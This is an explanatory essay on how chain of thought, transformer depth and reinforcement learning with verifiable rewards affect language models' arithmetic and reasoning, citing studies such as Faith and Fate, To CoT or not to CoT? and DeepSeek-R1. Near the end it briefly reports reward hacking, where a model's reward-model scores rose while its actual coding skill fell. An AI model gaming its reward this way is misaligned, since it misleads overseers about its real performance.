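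*Faith and Fate* (2023) made multiplication a well-known test case. Dziri and colleagues drew each problem as a graph, with points for the intermediate results and arrows showing which results depend on which. The accuracy of the GPT models of the time dropped as the graphs grew. The researchers argued that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data instead of carrying out the whole procedure. They saw this as a limit of transformers, the type of network behind all the models discussed here. Those GPT models are long out of date, but what limits a transformer is still an open question.

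In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer, small enough to examine in full, on 80,800 multiplications of one four-digit number by another. They wrote all the numbers with the units digit first, so that the carries ran in the same direction as the writing. Even so, after standard training the network got only about 1% of the products completely right, though it got about 81% of the individual digits right. A network with 12 layers did no better.

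The mistakes were in the middle digits of the answer. The network quickly learned the first two digits it wrote (units and tens) and the last (the leading digit), and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the other four. To see why, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how much the logits for each answer digit moved. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer did not respond properly to the factor digits they depend on.

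Two changes to the training each fixed this. In the first, called implicit chain of thought, the training examples began with the working written out, including the partial products and running sums. At each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then reached 100% accuracy without writing any working. The second change used no written working at any stage. Instead, the researchers also trained the network to predict the running total at each digit (the fifth column of the table above), and accuracy reached 99%.

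Both repairs worked on a network with the same two layers as the one that failed, so the failed network was large enough for the task. In the network trained with implicit chain of thought, each attention head in the first layer attended to one digit from each factor and stored information about their product at an earlier token's position. Heads in the second layer then collected the stored products needed for the next digit. Standard training, which rewards only correct next tokens, got stuck before it found such an arrangement.

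This changes the choice that the MMLU results left open. A network may have enough layers to run a procedure in one pass and still not learn it, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to. Four-digit multiplication is a narrow test, though, and the second repair works only if someone already knows that the model needs to be taught the running total. Size may also help. Bai and colleagues cite another group's 2-billion-parameter model, trained on multiplication, whose accuracy levelled off at 95%.

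The later paper *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distant dependencies in multiplication come from laying the digits out in a single line. If the digit products sit in a two-dimensional grid, as in the school method, each step depends only on neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. This is a good argument about multiplication, and it explains why the failure looks so odd in networks with billions of parameters. But it helps language models less, because they receive exam questions as a line of tokens and have to build any grid internally.

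### How hard a problem can recent models solve at once?

The networks in these experiments are small or old, and commercial models have become much better at direct answers. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured how much better. The prompt gave ten solved examples and demanded the number alone, with no explanation. One test consisted of generated expressions with five to seven operations, such as

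(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down to a whole number. The innermost product is −805. Dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, multiplying by −68 gives 1,836, and subtracting this from −65 gives −1,901. Since 77 − −56 is 133, the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Five of the six operations form a chain in which each needs the result of the one before.

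The problems are not multiple choice, so guessing would score close to zero. The table gives the scores when the prompt contains the problem once and when it contains the same problem ten times.

| Model | Stated once | Stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

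The second test had 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from an American contest for middle schools. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of them when it answered directly and 90.6% when it could first write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Greenblatt had to assemble a new collection because the usual ones were contaminated. On past papers from well-known American contests, Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% without any working and did no worse on harder problems than on easy ones, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

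Greenblatt's companion post, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, converts such scores into a time horizon, which is how long a strong high-school competitor would need for a problem that the model solves half the time without a chain of thought (CoT). Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more trustworthy than the number of minutes. If the doubling has continued, the best models of late 2026 would be at about nine minutes.

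Stating the problem ten times helped even though the repeats contain no new information. Meaningless filler also helped, though not for every model. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems from 45% to 51%, as much as five repeats did, but filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the generated expressions from 53.2% to 31.8%.

Extra tokens probably help because each one gives the network another position at which to compute and store something. *Reading Between the Dots*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports this with experiments on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models whose parameters are public. Attention carried information from the question through the filler to the answer, and transplanting the stored state at the filler positions from one problem into another swapped the answers too. Bai's small network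 similarly stored its digit products at earlier positions. GPT-3.5 could not use filler this way in 2023, as Singh and Strouse's failed attempt with extra spaces showed.

Extra token positions let a model do more in parallel, but they don't add layers, so unlike written working, they can't make a chain of dependent steps much longer.

### Recalling a fact takes fewer steps

Recall looks different inside the same kind of network. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

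A model can easily do two dependent steps in one pass, and a shortcut can compensate if one step is weak. Text about Texas states its capital repeatedly, for example, so training can store the fact directly. Multiplication has no such backup, because there are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers and Bai's training set covered about one in a thousand of them. Models do well at the parts of arithmetic they can memorise, like the sum of 6 and 9.

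Recall also tolerates imprecision better than calculation does. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model reads about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, pain under the ribs, a headache and raised liver enzymes. Features for most of these signs activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggests asking about disturbed vision. Pregnancy counts for the most, and a slightly weak signal from the headache would probably not change the suggestion, because the other signs also point to preeclampsia. But in 347 × 268, losing the carry of 7 from the tens column changes the hundreds digit from 9 to 2, and no other column can correct it.

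## Why does writing out the steps help with calculation and hardly at all with recall?

When a model writes "carry 7" partway through a multiplication, the next forward pass can read that carry and use all its layers for the next step. Written steps give a model more passes to compute in and a place to keep partial results.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributes models' trouble with long sums to having to answer in one pass. The paper trains them to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", an early form of the chain of thought. For 29 + 57, a training example records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with a carry of 0, and ends with the answer, 86. Writing out the steps can also stop small errors from growing. A partial result inside the network is a vector that may be slightly off, and later layers can magnify the error, but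 a written digit is exactly 6 or exactly 7.

Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits, some with a scratchpad, where they wrote out the steps before answering. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad solved the sums, while even the largest model without one failed. On sums with nine and ten digits, longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size. The scratchpad also helped a model with 137 billion parameters to evaluate polynomials. Given four solved examples, it got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out the value of each term. But with only 374 Python problems to learn from, a model trained to predict a program's output directly got 10% right, and one trained to write out every step of the program's execution got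 5%.

Large models turned out not to need this training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM set a record on GSM8K, the primary-school word problems. They reported gains on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles and commonsense questions. The arithmetic gains have held up much better than the commonsense ones.

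### An exam question in five steps

Godoy's collection includes a mathematics question labelled as coming from the 2020 exam of IME, Brazil's military engineering institute. The angles θ₁, θ₂, …, θ₁₀₀ form an arithmetic progression, so each exceeds the one before it by the same amount. Given that θ₁₁ + θ₂₆ + θ₇₅ + θ₉₀ = π/4, the question asks for the sine of the sum of all 100 angles. The options are −1, −√2/2, 0, √2/2 and 1.

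The problem gives too little information to find the individual angles, but the solver doesn't need them. Moving one place forward from θ₁ adds the common difference, and moving one place back from θ₁₀₀ subtracts it, so θ₂ + θ₉₉ equals θ₁ + θ₁₀₀. Likewise, any two angles whose positions add up to 101 have that same sum. Since 11 + 90 and 26 + 75 both make 101, θ₁₁ + θ₉₀ equals θ₂₆ + θ₇₅.

| Step | Result to keep | What it needs |
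|---|---|---|
| 1. Pair the four given angles | θ₁₁ + θ₉₀ and θ₂₆ + θ₇₅ each equal θ₁ + θ₁₀₀ | The positions add up to 101 |
| 2. Halve the given total | θ₁ + θ₁₀₀ = π/8 | Step 1 and the given π/4 |
| 3. Add up all 50 pairs | 50 × π/8 = 25π/4 | Step 2 |
| 4. Remove the full turns | 25π/4 − 6π = π/4 | Step 3 |
| 5. Take the sine | √2/2 | Step 4 |

Each step after the first needs the result of the previous one. A model that answers with a single letter has to compute π/8, then 25π/4, then the leftover π/4 in successive layers, without writing any of them down. If it writes out the steps, it can read each result back, and the next line needs only that result and a familiar rule.

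The options include the results of likely mistakes. Forgetting to halve in step 2, or counting 100 pairs instead of 50, gives a total of 25π/2, whose sine is 1. Making both mistakes gives 0. A model could also ignore the progression and choose the correct letter by luck, because the sine of the π/4 printed in the question is √2/2 too.

### What theorists have proved

To find a ball hidden under one of five cups after a list of shuffles, a person follows the shuffles in order, so a longer list takes longer. A transformer that answers without writing out steps has the same number of layers whether the list has ten shuffles or ten thousand.

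*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how writing out steps expands the range of problems a transformer can solve. It builds on an earlier proof that a transformer that answers without writing out steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of logic gates can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the circuit can grow wider. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that tracking five objects through a series of shuffles lies outside this class. The table shows how the limit changes as the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n.

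| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it helps |
| In proportion to n | Includes everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once, such as tracking the ball |
| As a polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

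The transformer tracks the ball by writing down the ball's position after each shuffle, and an attention head looks up the next shuffle on the list.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can, with T written steps, compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. In the proof, the model writes one token per gate. Attention fetches the two values that feed the gate, the MLP works out the gate's output, and the model writes that output as a token. The model can then read the token as input, so it starts the next gate from the first layer.

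Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on generated problems. In one task, the network had to combine a list of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing, and only the networks that wrote out steps did well. In another, the network had to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime. Starting from 5 with the prime 23, the results are 2, 4, 16, 3. Even a one-layer network could do this when it wrote out the steps.

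Training on written steps also gives a network more information, which might have explained the gains. To check, the researchers trained a comparison group to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back as input. On the tasks that seem to need sequential work, this group did far worse than the networks that could read their own steps. A network can add a list of numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7 in parallel, and on that task shallow networks in the comparison group did well unless the list was long.

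These proofs are weaker evidence about exam questions than they may seem, because they concern inputs that grow without limit, while the IME question has five steps and a commercial model has dozens of layers. They also rest on conjectures that most experts believe but nobody has proved. The hardest case for them to explain is multiplication, which belongs to TC⁰. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer can solve every problem in that class in one pass if it is wide enough, has enough numerical precision and may use different weights for each input length. The theory therefore doesn't explain why training failed to teach Bai's network four-digit multiplication.

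The positive results are also limited, because the proofs construct suitable weights by hand and do not show that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge this, and their construction also needs small changes to the standard design. Later work has not changed the general picture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Extra depth can partly substitute for written steps. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a task that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only with written steps, but that a transformer can solve without them if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

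### Which questions gain from written steps

If the account so far is right, written steps should help on questions where each step depends on earlier results, and help little on other questions. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, is the broadest test of this prediction. The researchers first searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best one for each method.

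On average, written steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a procedure), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. The researchers did not count this as a real improvement, because written steps also take more computation.

Some of the exceptions also fit this account. One of the largest gains outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic came on MMLU's moral scenarios, which ask for two judgments at once. Writing down the first judgment lets a model then work on the second, so the gain suggests that GPT-3 struggled with these questions more because they combined two tasks than because its moral judgment was poor.

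Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets and no solved examples in the prompt. The table's last column shows the share of errors that written steps removed, because groups of questions that start with high scores have less room to improve.

| Kind of question | Direct answer | Written steps | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 | 36% |
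| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 | 4% |

"Soft reasoning" covers inferences in ordinary language, such as solving a short murder mystery. On commonsense questions, writing out the steps removed only one error in 25, and the high starting scores do not explain why the gain was so small.

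Some gains on single datasets were much larger than these averages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, went from 18.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K, a gain of 66.9 points. Llama 3.1 70B gained 41.6 points on MATH, which has harder, high-school problems. The paper presents these as the largest gains, but in its full results Qwen 2 7B gained 67.2 points on GSM8K and GPT-4o mini gained 45.3 on MATH.

Written steps help less when each step is hard. GSM8K-Hard contains the GSM8K problems with larger numbers. With written steps, GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard. The method is the same in both, but the model still has to work out every product it writes, and models multiply large numbers poorly in a single pass.

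### The equals sign

To find where the gain on MMLU came from, the researchers compared items with and without an equals sign in the question or the model's answer, and did the same for MMLU Pro, a harder successor. For Llama 3.1 70B, items with an equals sign accounted for 94% of the gain on MMLU, close to the "as much as 95%" that the paper highlights.

That figure is near the top of the range for the 14 models, whose shares run from 9.8% to 100% with a median of about 62%. The share varies less on MMLU Pro, where the median is about 89% and only one model is below 79%.

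The results are easier to compare as gains per question, so the table divides each group's contribution to the total gain by the group's share of the questions.

| Test and model | Questions with an equals sign | Gain on these (points) | Gain on the rest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 10.3% | 23 | 2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6% | 17 | under 1 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 6 | 6 |
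| MMLU Pro, GPT-4o | 44.1% | 39 | 1 |
| MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 70B | 39.6% | 28 | under 1 |

GPT-4o's result on MMLU shows how shares of the total gain can mislead. Only 58% of its gain came from questions with an equals sign, but these make up a tenth of the test, and the gain per question was about ten times as large on them as on the others. Llama 2 7B, the oldest and weakest of the 14 models, is a real exception because written steps helped it equally on both kinds of question.

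The marker misses questions that take several steps but no equations, like the moral scenarios. It also depends partly on the model's own output, so the same question can count as mathematical for one model and not for another. If a model writes equations mostly when it already knows how to solve a problem, the marker will exaggerate the benefit of writing out the steps. The researchers noticed the equals sign through a classifier they had trained on the words in the questions and answers, but the classifier did no better than the sign alone.

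### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Solving a word problem means deciding what to calculate and then calculating it, and written steps could help with either part. To find out which, Sprague and colleagues had models write the plan separately, as a short computer program for mathematics or a set of formal statements for logic. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, and Kelly says that count is 20% too high. A plan for finding the true number would be a program that divides 48 by 1.2, without giving the answer, 40.

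The model then had to give the answer immediately after the plan, work through the plan in writing, or hand the plan to outside software (a Python interpreter or a logic solver). The table shows the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, with solved examples in every prompt. ContextHub tests formal logic, and its figures are for the easier deductive questions.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub |
|---|---|---|---|
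| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Written steps, no separate plan | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% |
| Plan, then outside solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% |

On GSM8K, the last row shows that the model's plans were nearly always right, since Python would have carried out a wrong plan and got a wrong answer. But when the model had to answer straight after writing a plan, it got only 42.2%, three points more than with no plan. Working through the plan in writing added another 52 points. The plan specifies which calculations to do but contains none of their results. Execution is therefore the main bottleneck on these problems, and the help comes from having the intermediate values on the page.

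Written steps are still an imperfect way to execute a plan. The outside solver beat them by 18 points on GSM8K-Hard and by 26 on ContextHub. It did not help on FOLIO, another logic test, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.0% with the solver and 72.4% with ordinary written steps. About a sixth of the formal statements the model wrote for FOLIO would not run. When the hard part is translating English into formal logic, planning is the bottleneck again.

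### Why recall has little to gain

One commonsense question in the same study asks where you would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The options include a bookstore, a train station and a mortuary. There is no partial result to write down for extra passes through the model to use.

Questions that combine several facts usually need only a short chain of steps. On MuSiQue, which has such questions, writing out the steps gave the 14 models no overall gain. GPT-4o rose from 70.1% to 73.5%, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. This agrees with Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas to Austin internally in a single pass.

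Writing out the steps also cannot supply a missing fact. A model can work out 25π/4 from the rules of arithmetic even if it has never seen the question, but it cannot work out the plot of Camilo's novel if nothing in its training described it. It can still compare the options one by one, which may explain some of the small gains on recall questions. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cites evidence that a model's confidence in its final answer often barely changes as it writes, which suggests that the answer was settled before the first step. It also cites tasks where written reasoning lowers the score, sometimes by a lot.

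Writing out the steps sometimes helps with recall. Sprague and colleagues tested 182 pairings of a model with a knowledge, soft reasoning or commonsense dataset, and found a statistically significant gain in 59 of them. But 26 of those 59 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, where most of the benefit came from mathematics.

### Do the findings hold for newer models?

The 14 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and direct answers are harder to measure in newer ones. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. They compared two ways of getting a direct answer. In the first, they asked for the final answer without working. In the second, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens,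 which left no room for steps.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, still gave long replies to 79% of the competition mathematics questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Written steps seemed to add only 2.7 points compared with these replies, but they added 16.0 points over forced direct answers. Among 29 smaller open models, the long replies to the same questions were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced direct answers and 46.9% for full chains of thought.

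A study that asks for a direct answer without checking that it got one can therefore understate how much written steps help with calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* is less exposed to this problem than most studies, because it checked where the answer appeared in each reply and found that direct prompts produced it almost at once. The problem may explain why asking for a chain of thought in *Alvorada-Bench* typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one point, since some models may have written steps even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. The fixed reply format, which also required a confidence score and a difficulty rating, may instead have left the conventional models little room for steps under any prompt.

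The finding of a small gain outside calculation has held up better. Ariel and colleagues kept one test, HotpotQA, back until they had finished the rest of their analysis, and the median gain from written steps was 0.7 points. This matches the average Sprague's team found for non-symbolic tasks in the 2024 papers, although HotpotQA tests reading more than memory, since answering its questions means combining facts from several Wikipedia passages supplied with them. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) found a similar pattern with images, where written steps led to marginal gains or losses on perception tasks.

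Written steps do not always help with exact tasks either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on single characters, such as checking whether a string is a palindrome. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with its reasoning mode off and 81.9% with it on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well both ways on four of the tasks. These models were already close to the maximum without written steps, so the steps mainly added chances to make a mistake. As models learn to do more in a single pass, written steps will probably stop helping with more of the easy calculations, and the gains will come from longer and harder problems.

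## What does the training of reasoning models add, and why does it lean on mathematics and code?

A prompt can get a conventional model to write out its steps. Developers of reasoning models also train the model on the results of its own written working, so that it learns which methods tend to produce correct answers. The first public evidence that this works was the release of o1, which OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* in September 2024. Later models have long since surpassed o1, so its results are now of historical interest.

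The gains over GPT-4o were largest on calculation. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in a single attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain varied by subject:

| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
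| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

o1 also beat GPT-4o on 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, so the improvement reached well beyond mathematics. It was small on average, however, because the overall MMLU score rose only from 88.0% to 90.8%.

OpenAI also gave difficult open-ended requests to GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, and asked people to compare the anonymous responses. The raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI concluded that the model did not suit every use.

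OpenAI described the training only in outline and kept the model's raw chains of thought private. The details of how to make a reasoning model became public four months later.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A longer account followed in the journal *Nature*, under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been through pretraining but had no training as a chatbot. They turned it into a model called R1-Zero without showing it any human-written solutions. Each training step went like this:

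1. The program picked 32 questions and asked the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, in a fixed format.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. The program drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the responses differed.
3. A checker compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. Following the format earned a further reward.
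4. The program worked out how far each response's reward lay above or below the average of its group of 16.
5. It adjusted the network to make the above-average responses more probable and the others less probable.

A signal computed by checking an answer automatically, as in step 3, is a verifiable reward. The quantity in step 4 is the group-relative advantage. For response i, with rewards r₁ to r₁₆ in the group, it is

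Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the calcium sulfite question, all in the right format. Four reach 30.0 litres, and twelve forget the impurities or make some other mistake. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages change with the number of correct responses:

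| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct response. If the responses to a question are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method works only on questions the model can already solve some of the time.

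The advantage applies to the whole response, so training also reinforces any bad step in a correct response. An attempt that reaches 30.0 through two mistakes that cancel out earns the full reward. This evens out over many questions, because sound steps appear in correct responses more often than unsound ones. The formula for the adjustment also limits how far one update can shift a response's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

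R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model generated about 5.3 million responses. DeepSeek puts the cost at about $202,000 in rented computing time, not counting the much larger job of pretraining the base model.

### What changed in the model's working

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the high-school problems in MATH, accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90% over the full run.

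The responses also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words that suggest checking or second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", were five to seven times as frequent by the end of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, was occasional between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a skill that emerged by itself. But the researchers also doubled the maximum response length at around step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit probably explains part of the late increase.

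One response that DeepSeek printed shows why going back can matter. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squared both sides twice and reached

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again from the original equation. The fourth-degree equation has four real solutions, which add up to 0, but squaring brings in false solutions. Only x = (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2 satisfies the original equation, so a solver who carried straight on and added up all four would get the wrong answer.

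A language model prompted to work in steps usually goes through a solution once. A reasoning model can check a result, drop an approach that fails and try another, and it spends more computation on harder questions. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Each token takes a forward pass, so R1 ran about twelve times as many per problem on average. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

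R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek had people rewrite some of it in a natural first-person style and trained R1 on the results. The *Nature* paper warns that R1's vivid, conversational style reflects the engineers' choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

### Why the training problems are mostly mathematics and code

R1's reinforcement learning used five kinds of question:

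| Kind | Questions | How the program sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Compares the final number, expression or equation with the known answer |
| Code | at least 17,000 | Runs the program on test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Compares the chosen option with the correct one |
| Logic | 15,000 | Compares the chosen option or number with the correct one |
| General requests | 66,000 | Uses another model's rating |

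Almost half of the science questions are chemistry and nearly a third are biology. None of the four kinds with checkable answers is devoted to the humanities.

This training uses problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, even though proofs are central to mathematics. A multiple-choice history question is as easy to check as one in chemistry.

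Checking has to be automatic mainly because people would take too long to do it. A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, but if a teacher needed ten minutes to mark an essay, marking 5.3 million essays would take more than 400 working years. Another model can do the marking instead, as DeepSeek arranged for general requests such as creative writing. It trained a reward model, a network that scores responses, on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared.

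Training can exploit a reward model's biases, a problem known as reward hacking. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward model's scores kept rising over about 700 steps while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used a reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For writing and other tasks without a reliable reward, it relied mainly on training the model to imitate example responses.

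Without this extra training, R1-Zero did poorly on open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares responses to such requests, it had a win rate of 24.7%, compared with 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the conventional model built from the same base, and 87.6% for R1.

A program could check which option a candidate chose in the exam question on *Heart, Head and Stomach*, but it couldn't check an essay arguing that the novel is a parody. Even on multiple-choice questions, rewarding correct answers improves recall less than calculation. If the model has never read anything about the novel, its 16 responses are all guesses, and reinforcing the lucky ones doesn't teach it the plot. By contrast, a correct response to the chemistry question contains steps that are useful for other questions too.

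### Attempts to reward other subjects

Adding short-answer questions from other subjects can broaden the training while keeping the automatic check. For *Nemotron-CrossThink* (2025), Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues collected questions in law, the social sciences, the humanities and science, and discarded open-ended questions with answers longer than ten words. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on different mixtures of questions and tested each on five general benchmarks, including MMLU and AGIEval, and two mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

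| Training questions | General tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| General only | 49.2% | 63.6% |
| Mathematics only | 51.2% | 74.3% |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.8% | 71.3% |

The mixture did best on the general tests, but only 1.6 points better than mathematics alone. More surprisingly, training on general questions alone produced lower scores on those tests than training on mathematics alone. Training on checkable mathematics apparently teaches habits that carry over to other subjects.

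The benefit of the mixture varied by subject and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, it beat mathematics-only training by 20.6% in law, 13.3% in business and even 7.2% in mathematics. These are relative gains, so a rise from 30% to 36% would count as 20%. On AGIEval, the mixture did 13.1% better in law and 9.9% better in English, but mathematics-only training did 1.8% better in mathematics.

Training on MMLU-style multiple-choice questions alone lowered the model's MMLU score from 74.2% to 69.8% and its score on 500 MATH problems from 48.3% to 22.0%. Removing the options from the questions in a broader mixture, so that the model had to produce the answer itself, raised the average score by 1.2 points. Akter and colleagues suggest that this works because guessing no longer earns a reward.

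Their check also shows the limits of this approach, because it requires an exact match. If the expected answer is "(A) Sky is blue", the response "(A) the sky is generally blue most times" gets no reward, and most humanities answers vary in wording far more than that.

The other approach replaces the single check with a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer, and had another model judge whether a response met them. In one version the reward is

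reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The checklist has two essential criteria, three important, one optional and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. A response that recommends 150 but doesn't explain the danger misses an important criterion and the pitfall, so it scores 3.7 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.70. Checking only the dose would give it full marks.

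The version that worked best gave the judge the whole checklist and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that had no checklist, it improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA Diamond. Both figures are relative gains. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the ingredients:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
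|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| A checklist written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

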